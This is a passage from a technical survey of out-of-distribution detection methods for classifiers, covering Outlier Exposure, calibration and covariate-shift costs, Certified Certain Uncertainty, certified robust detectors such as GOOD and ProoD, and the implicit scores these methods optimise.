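The gains on text were similar. Average AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup topics, from 82.1% to 99.3% for question types, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for film review sentiment. The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate barely changed, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took longer but gave a lower error rate (4.26%) and a lower FPR95 (6.15%).

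Because the training target is a flat prediction, the detector can also score an input by the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which takes every class into account. On Tiny ImageNet, this score raised average AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5%. Nearly all of the difference can come from one kind of input, such as Gaussian noise, for which AUROC rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran Lee and colleagues' code, this time with its default settings and a single model for all OOD collections. On CIFAR-10, plain confidence had an average AUROC of 88.1%. Training with GAN-generated outliers raised it to 89.6%, and training the same network further on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The corresponding FPR95 values, where lower is better, were 32.3%, 37.3% and 11.8%. Because the last network had seen both kinds of outlier, the test does not compare them directly, but real outliers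 alone had done slightly better in the main experiment, with a different network. Much of the GAN's original advantage seems to have depended on tuning it for each test.

### What the outliers teach

The averages include some near-OOD tests on which Outlier Exposure made almost no difference. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. The hardest test for the Places365 classifier used 69 scene categories that Places365 leaves out. AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1% on that test, compared with 63.0% to 86.5% on ImageNet photographs. The outliers used to train this classifier were also ImageNet photographs, from other classes, so it may have learned to recognise the style of the ImageNet collection. That would not help it detect new scenes photographed in the same way as the Places365 training scenes.

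*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a general problem in which detectors overfit the covariate shift between datasets. Newer results on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark are consistent with this explanation. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared ordinary training with plain Outlier Exposure, using confidence as the score.

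| ID images and training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy on ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.0% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, with outliers | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 80.3% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with outliers | 88.3% | 81.4% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200, ordinary | 83.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-200, with outliers | 84.5% | 88.2% | 85.8% |

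For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD gain was twice the far-OOD gain, although near-OOD inputs should be harder to detect. The training outliers in the CIFAR experiments were Tiny ImageNet images from 597 classes, and half of the near-OOD test set consists of Tiny ImageNet images from other classes, so the detector had been trained on images from the same source. On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD gain was only about one point, and far-OOD detection got worse.

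But resemblance to the outliers cannot be the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC on emojis and icons rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. They attribute this generalisation to the variety of the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, they used between 10 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of the flagged inputs are really OOD. This area was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and hardly changed after that. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 were almost useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The number of outlier images mattered much less, since 50,000 images from the web collection did nearly as well as the full procedure.

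Closeness to the ID data still mattered somewhat. In the text experiments, detection improved when Hendrycks and colleagues edited the outliers to look more like the ID text. Otherwise, the network could tell the two apart by some trivial cue and learn nothing more useful. Similarly, ID images with added noise failed as outliers because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. Giving extra weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest test inputs but slightly hurt detection of noise.

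Blending ID images with real outliers can produce training outliers that are both varied and close to the boundary. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one such method, MixOE, which takes a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of an ID image and an outlier. In Wan and colleagues' tests, MixOE did worse than plain Outlier Exposure on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was 81.0%, compared with 88.3% for Outlier Exposure. Placing outliers near the boundary therefore does not guarantee better detection.

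### Whether the trained confidence is a good probability

These results show only that the trained confidence ranks inputs well. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, lists Outlier Exposure among the detection methods that do not explicitly rely on uncertainty quantification. But the classifier still outputs class probabilities, and users will read them as probabilities, so their calibration matters.

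Lee and colleagues checked calibration only on ID images, using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence. For CIFAR-10, training with generated outliers reduced this error from 18.5% to 14.6%. Temperature scaling without outliers reduced it to 7.1%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 6.2%. The outliers therefore added little on ID inputs beyond temperature scaling, which needs much less computation.

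Hendrycks and colleagues ran a test closer to the combined job, mixing equal numbers of ID and OOD images and counting every prediction for an OOD image as wrong. They applied temperature scaling to each classifier, trained with and without Outlier Exposure, and chose the temperature on held-out ID images. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy.

| ID images | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling and outliers |
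|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

This is the best evidence that one trained number can serve as both a detection score and a probability of being right, but the result depends on the even mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of the ID inputs at a certain confidence, and half of all inputs at that confidence are OOD. The calibrated confidence would then be about 0.45, because the classifier is wrong on the OOD inputs. If only one in twenty were OOD, it would be about 0.855. No fixed confidence can be correct for both mixtures. The problem shrinks as the detector improves, because fewer confidence levels then contain a mix of ID and OOD inputs. In theory, the loss has a mixture built in, because its ideal solution blends the label probabilities with the uniform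 distribution according to how likely the input is under each source.

Because softmax confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, Hendrycks and colleagues also tried stretching the scale so that it starts at zero:

$$c' = \frac{c - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

For CIFAR-10, this reduced the gap after Outlier Exposure from 9.3% to 6.7%. With few classes, however, the correction distorts the ID probabilities. For the cat-and-dog classifier, it lowers the confidence for the blurred cat from 0.55 to 0.10, even though the label is still right 55% of the time if the original confidence was calibrated. With ten classes, 0.55 would fall only to 0.50.

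Outlier Exposure can also make confidence worse at finding a classifier's mistakes on ID inputs. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 300,000 random images as outliers and three network architectures. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones fell by between one and about two points on every architecture, including a drop from 88.5% to 86.4% on a wide residual network. For the same network, the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was almost unchanged for two of the architectures and fell by 1.7 points for the third.

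Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the flat target lowers confidence on correct ID predictions too, and packs the features of each class more tightly. Tight classes are easier to separate from outliers, but a misclassified image sits among the correctly classified ones, so its features give little sign that it was hard to classify. A classifier can therefore improve on Hendrycks and colleagues' mixed test, where half of the inputs are OOD, while getting worse at selective prediction on ID inputs.

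Their remedy, OpenMix, replaces the flat target with an extra "reject" class and blends each outlier with a training image. A blend that is 70% cat gets the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "reject". Zhu and colleagues report that the reject class alone helped little, but that adding the blending improved detection of mistakes and gave strong OOD detection from the same classifier. The earlier *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) keeps the flat target and adds a penalty that pulls average confidence on ID data towards the classifier's training accuracy. This would prevent a general drop in confidence, but in the many networks that get nearly all of their training data right, it would also encourage overconfidence on new inputs.

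### The cost under covariate shift

A classifier that has learned to be unsure about unfamiliar images may also mislabel covariate-shifted ones, such as the blurred cat. Li and colleagues tested this by training two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with the same Tiny ImageNet outliers that Wan and colleagues used. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and averaged results over three runs. The covariate-shifted test images of CIFAR-10's classes came from STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain photographs from other sources, and from CIFAR-10-C, which contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as motion blur, snow and JPEG compression.

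Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on the shifted images by over 10%. It improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look least like the outliers. Li and colleagues conclude that the method improves detection but worsens generalisation, and that this is a bad trade-off wherever users would rather have a right answer than a warning.

They also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary ID images, which the other measurements do not support. Wan and colleagues, with the same architecture and outliers, found a loss of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and colleagues found 0.1 points after fine-tuning. Neither figure covers shifted images, where the damage may come partly from the choice of outliers. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from ImageNet, and so did the outliers, so the network may have learned to be unsure about anything that looks like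 an ImageNet picture. That would not explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The same problem may also appear in the original text experiments. After Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a film-review classifier to Wikipedia sentences, its AUROC for detecting film reviews from another website, IMDB, as out-of-distribution rose from 54% to 86%. They counted this as a success, but the change of website is a covariate shift, so the classifier had become less sure about reviews it should have been able to label.

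Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, had already reported that several detection methods trained on outliers lose accuracy under noise, in some cases about 15% under slight noise. They derived a lower bound that connects the loss to the flat target:

$$\text{error under covariate shift} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new classes}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)\big]^{1/2} - 2d$$

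Here $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures how differently a model can behave on covariate-shifted inputs and inputs from new classes. As training flattens the predictions for new classes, the KL term shrinks and the minimum error rises. If $d$ is large, the bound is too low to matter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that $d$ is often small, because some OOD inputs closely resemble ID ones.

The "error" in this bound is cross-entropy, which can rise without any change in accuracy. If a classifier's confidence in a correct label drops from 0.95 to 0.55, its cross-entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.60, but the label is still right. The theorem explains why confidence should fall on blurred or noisy inputs, but not why the labels become wrong. One plausible link is that flatter predictions leave a smaller gap between the top two classes, so a little noise can reverse their order. Zhang, Feng and colleagues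 report that the trade-off is avoidable. Their method trains separate kinds of uncertainty for new classes and for covariate shift, and they say it detects OOD inputs as well as the best existing methods without the loss of accuracy.

Some researchers disagree that a detector should accept every covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that such shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. In its experiments, classification accuracy dropped substantially on images containing naturally occurring artefacts, and a warning about such an image is useful in medicine. This is a good argument for low confidence on badly degraded inputs, but it does not justify the accuracy lost with Outlier Exposure in Li and colleagues' test, where the ordinary network labelled more of the same images correctly.

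### Changing the target, the outliers or the score

Recent variants each replace one part of the method. Wan and colleagues change the target. They argue that a flat target forces the classifier to ignore similarities between classes and outside images, such as a school bus looking more like a truck than like a cat. Their method, AOE, softens the classifier's own prediction by dividing the logits by a temperature learned during training, and uses the result as the target. For example, at a temperature of 4, a prediction of 0.94 "truck", 0.05 "dog" and 0.02 "cat" becomes a target of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. Compared with plain Outlier Exposure, AOE raised far-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.2% to 89.2% on ImageNet-200. The ImageNet-200 result is still below the 90.1% of an ordinary classifier.

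The control experiments make the explanation less certain. Random class labels for the outliers carry no information about trucks and buses, yet they gave a far-OOD AUROC of 83.6% on CIFAR-100, also above the flat target's 81.4%. If the labels are drawn uniformly, random labels and a flat target produce the same loss on average. Their results differ by about two points, and each has a run-to-run spread of more than one point, which suggests that much of the difference between such variants is chance.

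Other variants address the supply of outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026), which works mainly with text, notes that a large and varied collection is hard to get for translation from a language with few speakers, and for recordings of faulty machines, because the machines seldom fail. *Position* cites 2021 work by Fort and colleagues showing that even a few outliers can help when fine-tuning a pretrained model. *BootOOD* (2025) uses only artificial outliers, which it constructs from the features of ID inputs. It shares Lee and colleagues' aim of training on ID data alone, but does not use a GAN.

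*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still trains with outliers but does not use confidence as the score. The method learns two subspaces of a network's features, one capturing the main variation among ID inputs and the other the main variation among outliers. It then reconstructs a new input's features from each subspace and uses the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. Because this score compares the input with both sources directly, detection no longer depends on the class probabilities.

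## Building a density model into the confidence

Outlier Exposure lowers confidence on inputs that resemble its training outliers, but the network's design doesn't keep confidence low on other unfamiliar inputs. In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) change the design with Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), which estimates the probability that an input is ID and uses it to scale down the classifier's confidence. CCU still trains on auxiliary outliers and uses confidence as the detection score, but that confidence has a provable upper limit far from the training data.

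### Mixing two predictions

Every input $x$ comes either from the ID distribution ($i$) or from the OOD distribution ($o$), so the probability of a label $y$ is a weighted average over the two cases:

$$p(y|x) = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + p(o|x)\,p(y|x,o)$$

For $p(y|x,i)$, CCU uses an ordinary softmax classifier. An OOD input gives no information about the label, so CCU sets $p(y|x,o)$ to $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

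$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\,p(x|o)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p(o)}{p(i)}$$

Here $p(x|i)$ and $p(x|o)$ are the densities of the input under the ID and OOD distributions, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of OOD to ID inputs. Meinke and Hein set $\lambda$ to 1.

Suppose there are ten classes, ID and OOD inputs are equally common, and the classifier's confidence is 0.99. The final confidence then depends on how the two densities compare.

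| ID density divided by OOD density | Probability of being ID | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the middle row, for example, the final confidence is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.545. The predicted label is the same in all three rows, because averaging with a uniform prediction moves all class probabilities towards $1/K$ without changing their order.

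### Fitting the densities and the classifier together

CCU models each density as a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped bumps:

$$p(x|i) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-d(x,\mu_j)^2/2\sigma_j^2}, \qquad p(x|o) = \sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2/2\tau_l^2}$$

The 100 ID bumps have centres $\mu_j$, widths $\sigma_j$ and heights $\alpha_j$, and the 100 OOD bumps have centres $\nu_l$, widths $\tau_l$ and heights $\beta_l$. The distance $d$ compares pixels but gives less weight to differences in directions in which the training images vary a lot. For the OOD mixture, Meinke and Hein use the web images of 80 Million Tiny Images as a stand-in for all natural images. Neural density models are more powerful, but we cannot directly control the densities they assign far from their training data.

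Training maximises the likelihood of inputs and labels together. Since $\log p(y,x) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$, the objective has two terms for labels and two for inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p(y|x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p(k|x')\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\log p(x')]$$

The outliers have no labels, so the second term averages over all $K$ classes, which is less noisy than drawing labels at random. The last two terms fit the Gaussians to the images. The first two train the classifier and also adjust the Gaussians, because $p(y|x)$ is the mixed prediction.

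Without the densities, $p(y|x)$ is just the softmax output and the last two terms of this objective disappear, which leaves the Outlier Exposure loss with its sign reversed. The weight in Outlier Exposure therefore corresponds to an assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs. The value of 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images assumes one OOD input for every two ID inputs.

### Why the confidence must fall far from the data

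Meinke and Hein's theorem requires every OOD Gaussian to be wider than every ID Gaussian. They enforce this during training by raising each OOD width to at least twice the largest ID width. Then, for any small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$.

The proof starts from the fact that the classifier's own probability cannot exceed 1. Writing $\xi$ for $p(x|i)/(\lambda\,p(x|o))$, this gives

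$$p(y|x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+K\xi}{1+\xi} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{K}\big(1+(K-1)\,\xi\big)$$

It is therefore enough to show that $(K-1)\,\xi$ falls below $\epsilon$. The ID density is at most the sum of its heights times its largest exponential, and the OOD density is at least as large as any one of its terms. That leaves one narrow Gaussian to compare with one wide one. The narrow one falls faster with distance, so $\xi$ goes to zero. The gap between their centres slows this down, but its effect on the exponent grows only linearly with distance, while the difference in widths has a quadratic effect. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives a sufficient distance from the nearest training input $x^*$:

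$$d(x,x^*) \;\geq\; d(x^*,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\sqrt{2\log\frac{(K-1)\sum_j\alpha_j}{\epsilon\,\lambda\,\beta}}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}-1$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ belong to the ID Gaussian nearest to $x$ relative to its width, and $\nu$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ belong to an OOD Gaussian. The distance is larger when $\epsilon$ is smaller or when OOD inputs are rarer, which makes $\lambda$ smaller.

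The condition printed in the paper omits a factor of 2 inside the square root that its proof produces. For example, suppose there are two classes, $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the ID and OOD Gaussians have equal height, widths of 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ respectively, and are both centred on a training input. The printed condition gives a distance of 3.03, where the confidence can still be 0.545. The corrected condition gives 4.29, where the confidence is at most 0.505, as the theorem requires. The error does not affect the main conclusion that confidence approaches $1/K$ as the distance grows.

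The proof uses no property of the classifier, so it also covers ReLU networks, whose own confidence usually approaches 100% far from the data. But because pixel values are limited, even the most distant possible image may not be far enough from the data for the theorem to apply.

### A guarantee over a whole ball

A second result is more useful for images. It limits the confidence everywhere within a distance $R$ of a chosen input $x_0$. In the worst case, a change of that size moves the input closer to every ID centre by $R$ and further from every OOD centre by $R$. The ratio of the ID density to the OOD density therefore cannot exceed

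$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_j)-R,\;0\}^2/2\sigma_j^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\tau_l^2}}$$

Substituting $b(R)/\lambda$ for $\xi$ in the earlier inequality gives an upper bound on the confidence. Because $b$ rises with $R$, a simple numerical search can find the largest ball in which the confidence stays below a chosen value. Keeping the confidence below 11% with ten classes and $\lambda = 1$ requires the ID density to be at most about 1.1% of the OOD density throughout the ball.

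Meinke and Hein used this result to test detectors in the worst case. For each ID dataset, they took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times $1/K$. They then searched each ball for the image on which a detector was most confident, using gradient steps from 50 starting points. The table gives AUROC for classifiers of CIFAR-10 on plain noise, the images found by this search, and photographs from CIFAR-100. ACET, a method by Hein and colleagues, runs a similar search during training and penalises the classifier's confidence on the images it finds.

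| Training method | Noise | Worst case around noise | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8% | 0.0% | 87.3% |
| GAN-generated outliers | 73.0% | 25.3% | 82.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.8% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| ACET | 100.0% | 99.9% | 86.9% |
| CCU | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.2% |

Outlier Exposure went from nearly perfect to the worst possible result, which shows that an average over random noise reveals little about the worst case. However, the comparison favours CCU because Meinke and Hein chose the balls based on where CCU had a guarantee. The balls are also large, and some of the images found in them look quite different from the original noise, although none of the balls contained a training or test image.

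CCU's 100% is a measured figure, and a stronger search might lower it by finding higher confidences. The guaranteed figure is 94.7%, because CCU had a confidence below 11% on 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. These low confidences may also be poorly calibrated. For them to be accurate, about nine in ten of the predicted labels on those images would have to be wrong. Those few images would then contain roughly four-fifths of all the classifier's mistakes, which seems unlikely.

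The density model made little difference on ordinary OOD images. CCU was slightly worse than Outlier Exposure at detecting CIFAR-100 photographs and better on some artificial images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its AUROC on smoothed noise was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for Outlier Exposure. CCU's error rate was slightly higher than that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (5.8% against 5.6%) and clearly higher on CIFAR-100 (25.9% against 23.3%), although Meinke and Hein say that it loses no accuracy.

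### Why the guarantee does not reach near-OOD inputs

A hundred Gaussians fitted to pixels can describe the overall colours and rough layout of a set of photographs, but they can't distinguish a cat from a leopard. A CIFAR-100 photograph may therefore have a high density under the ID mixture, which would make the limit on its confidence too loose to be useful. Detection then depends on the classifier, which has no guarantee. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives the same explanation, that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough for complex image tasks.

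Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested CCU on OOD images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is barely visible. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, these changes cut CCU's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 93.0% to 23.3%. Its guaranteed AUROC, computed from the upper limits on confidence, was zero. CCU failed partly because its guarantee covers ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid large enough to contain all the allowed changes was so big that the limits were useless even around noise.

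### Certified detectors since CCU

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, GOOD, limits the confidence without a density model. It replaces each pixel with the interval of values the pixel could take, then computes the possible range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges at the last layer limit how far one logit can exceed another, and therefore limit the confidence. GOOD trains the network to make this limit low on outliers.

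This worked very well for a classifier of house numbers, which had an accuracy of 96.3% and a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-100. It worked less well for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When training applied the limit to all outliers, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 54.2%, but the AUROC on unaltered images was only 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary classifier. Applying the limit to only the easiest 80% of outliers lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3% and raised the AUROC on unaltered images to 85.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this trade-off to outliers that showed CIFAR-10 classes, since the network could meet the limit on those only by lowering its confidence on ID images too. GOOD also needs shallow networks, because the intervals become too wide in deep ones, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90%.

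ProoD, the 2021 method of Meinke and colleagues, returns to CCU's mixture formula but replaces the Gaussians with a small network, called a discriminator, that estimates $p(i|x)$ directly. Only the discriminator needs the interval calculation. Since the classifier's probability is at most 1, the final confidence is at most

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\max p(i|x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

where the maximum is over all allowed changes to the input. If the discriminator's estimate cannot exceed 0.2, for example, the confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.28. The classifier can then be a deep network trained with Outlier Exposure. ProoD also keeps a version of the far-away guarantee by making all the weights in the discriminator's last layer negative. Its last hidden features cannot be negative, and in every case the researchers checked, some of them grow without limit as the input moves away. The estimate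 of $p(i|x)$ then falls to zero.

| ID images | OOD images | Accuracy on ID images | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | Flowers | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

ProoD matched the accuracy of Outlier Exposure and came close to its ordinary detection results, so adding the guarantee barely reduced performance. The guarantee is modest, however, since a constant score would get 50% under any attack. Meinke and colleagues also say that no current method has a useful guarantee for the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, which a working detector would need. ProoD's guarantee also covers only altered OOD images, so it does not prevent someone from altering an ID image to make the detector reject it.

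In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) kept ProoD's discriminator and put an image-denoising network in front of the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this raised average AUROC under attack from 64.2% to 83.2%. When they retrained all the methods with one architecture, the gain was smaller, from 64.6% to 71.7%. The guaranteed AUROC for small pixel changes did not improve, because it depends on the discriminator.

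They also propose a guarantee for any classifier, based on randomized smoothing, which averages the classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes only gradually as the input changes, so if the confidence at one point is $p$, the confidence nearby is at most $p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This limit is 0.80 at $p = 0.6$, but it exceeds 1 when $p$ is above about 0.66 and so no longer constrains the confidence. They have no certificate when $p$ is 0.5 or lower, and they gave such inputs a score of zero, the best possible score for an OOD image. Their guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for this method is therefore not comparable to ProoD's figures, and it does not rule out an attack that pushes AUROC lower.

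Others have applied smoothing to related tasks. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a certified AUROC of 98.2% for finding defects in one category of industrial images. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) applies smoothing to classifiers that can output "uncertain". One such CIFAR-10 classifier output "uncertain" more often on 200 CIFAR-100 photographs of telephones and keyboards than on ID images.

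Most detectors still have no such guarantee. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes state-of-the-art detectors as "highly susceptible to adversarial attacks". The paper's detector combines the median score over noisy copies of an input with a measure of how much the scores vary. It beat earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points under the attacks tested, but a stronger attack might do more damage.

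A detector can also keep its guarantee on false alarms while missing almost all outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that keeps learning from unlabelled inputs and has a certified limit on false alarms. As an attacker moved the outliers closer to ID examples, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

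### Which score Outlier Exposure implicitly uses

CCU and Outlier Exposure performed similarly on ordinary photographs, and Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why. They worked out what several methods trained on outliers would learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Each method's detection score turned out to depend on at most two quantities: the probability $p(i|x)$ that the input is ID, and the ideal classifier's confidence $c(x) = \max_y p(y|x,i)$. They found three scores, all higher for inputs that look more ID:

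$$s_1 = p(i|x) \qquad s_2 = p(i|x)\,c(x) \qquad s_3 = p(i|x)\,c(x) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

Outlier Exposure implicitly uses $s_3$, which is also CCU's confidence. To see why, take the loss at a single input that could have come from either source. With probability $p(i|x)$ it is a labelled ID input, and otherwise it is an outlier with a uniform target. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_k \Big[\,p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}\Big]\log \hat p_k$$

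where $\hat p_k$ is the network's output for class $k$. The terms in brackets sum to 1, so this is an ordinary cross-entropy, and it is smallest when each $\hat p_k$ equals its bracket. The ideal output is therefore CCU's mixture, even though the network has no density model.

One version of Liu and colleagues' energy score trains the classifier to give ID inputs low energy and outliers high energy. The ideal energy is a decreasing linear function of $p(i|x)$, so it ranks inputs exactly as $s_1$ does. The energy can change without affecting the class probabilities, so the same logits can represent doubt about the source in their energy and doubt about the label in their softmax. A classifier with an extra class for outliers can produce $s_1$ from the probability of that class, or $s_2$ from the largest of the other probabilities.

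If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, $s_1$ is the best possible detection score. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the case where the two distributions differ, using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the training outliers for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of OOD images wrongly accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. In the last three rows, one network estimates both $p(i|x)$ and the class probabilities.

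| Method | Score | Average of seven OOD sets | CIFAR-100 | Unseen OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Confidence | 53.0% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | $s_3$ | 15.2% | 54.1% | 3.5% |
| Energy training | $s_1$ | 18.6% | 65.6% | 1.4% |
| Joint network | $s_1$ | 19.6% | 77.5% | 0.04% |
| Joint network | $s_2$ | 16.0% | 58.8% | 0.6% |
| Joint network | $s_3$ | 16.1% | 58.7% | 0.7% |

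The joint network's $s_1$ was almost perfect on new images from OpenImages but worse than an ordinary classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100. It had learned to recognise its training outliers, and CIFAR-100 photographs look more like CIFAR-10 than like those outliers. Including the classifier's confidence corrected much of this. Outlier Exposure, the extra class and the joint network all had error rates between 18.4% and 19.6%, averaged over five combinations of ID data and outliers, whichever of the three scores they used. Ordinary training had an error rate of 60.8%.

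Training the two parts together mattered more than the formula. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, $s_3$ wrongly accepted 21.4% of OOD images when separate networks estimated $p(i|x)$ and the class probabilities, compared with 16.1% for one network trained to estimate both. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 41.9% and 33.1%.

### What a single confidence hides

Because the mixture combines both kinds of uncertainty into one number, it can give the same confidence to an input that might need a second opinion on its label and one that might not belong to any of the classes. With ten classes, an input that is certainly ID and has a classifier confidence of 0.5 gets a final confidence of 0.5. An input with a 0.44 chance of being ID and a classifier confidence of 1 gets 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about 0.50.

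Bitterwolf and colleagues give a more extreme example. A classifier has to identify which country issued a one-euro coin, and it is trained with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side gives no information about the label, even though it clearly shows a coin. The table assumes ten countries and shows all four inputs.

| Input | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
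|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly ID, classifier confidence 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.44 chance of being ID, classifier confidence 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Common side of a coin | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ can distinguish the coin from the chip, but a perfectly trained Outlier Exposure model cannot, because its ideal output is uniform for both. Partly for this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when little is known about future OOD inputs.

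Merging also makes the ranking depend on how common OOD inputs are. Changing $\lambda$ never changes the order of the $s_1$ values, but it can change the order of the $s_3$ values. When OOD and ID inputs are equally common, the two inputs tie at $s_3 = 0.50$. If OOD inputs are instead a tenth as common as ID inputs, the second input's $s_3$ rises to 0.90 while the first input's stays at 0.50, so the input that may be OOD looks much safer than the one that is certainly ID.

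CCU and ProoD compute $p(i|x)$ separately before combining it with the classifier's probabilities, so an engineer can read it alongside the classifier's own confidence. Outlier Exposure provides only the combined probabilities, which are not enough to recover both $p(i|x)$ and the classifier's own confidence.

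## Disagreement among models as a detection score

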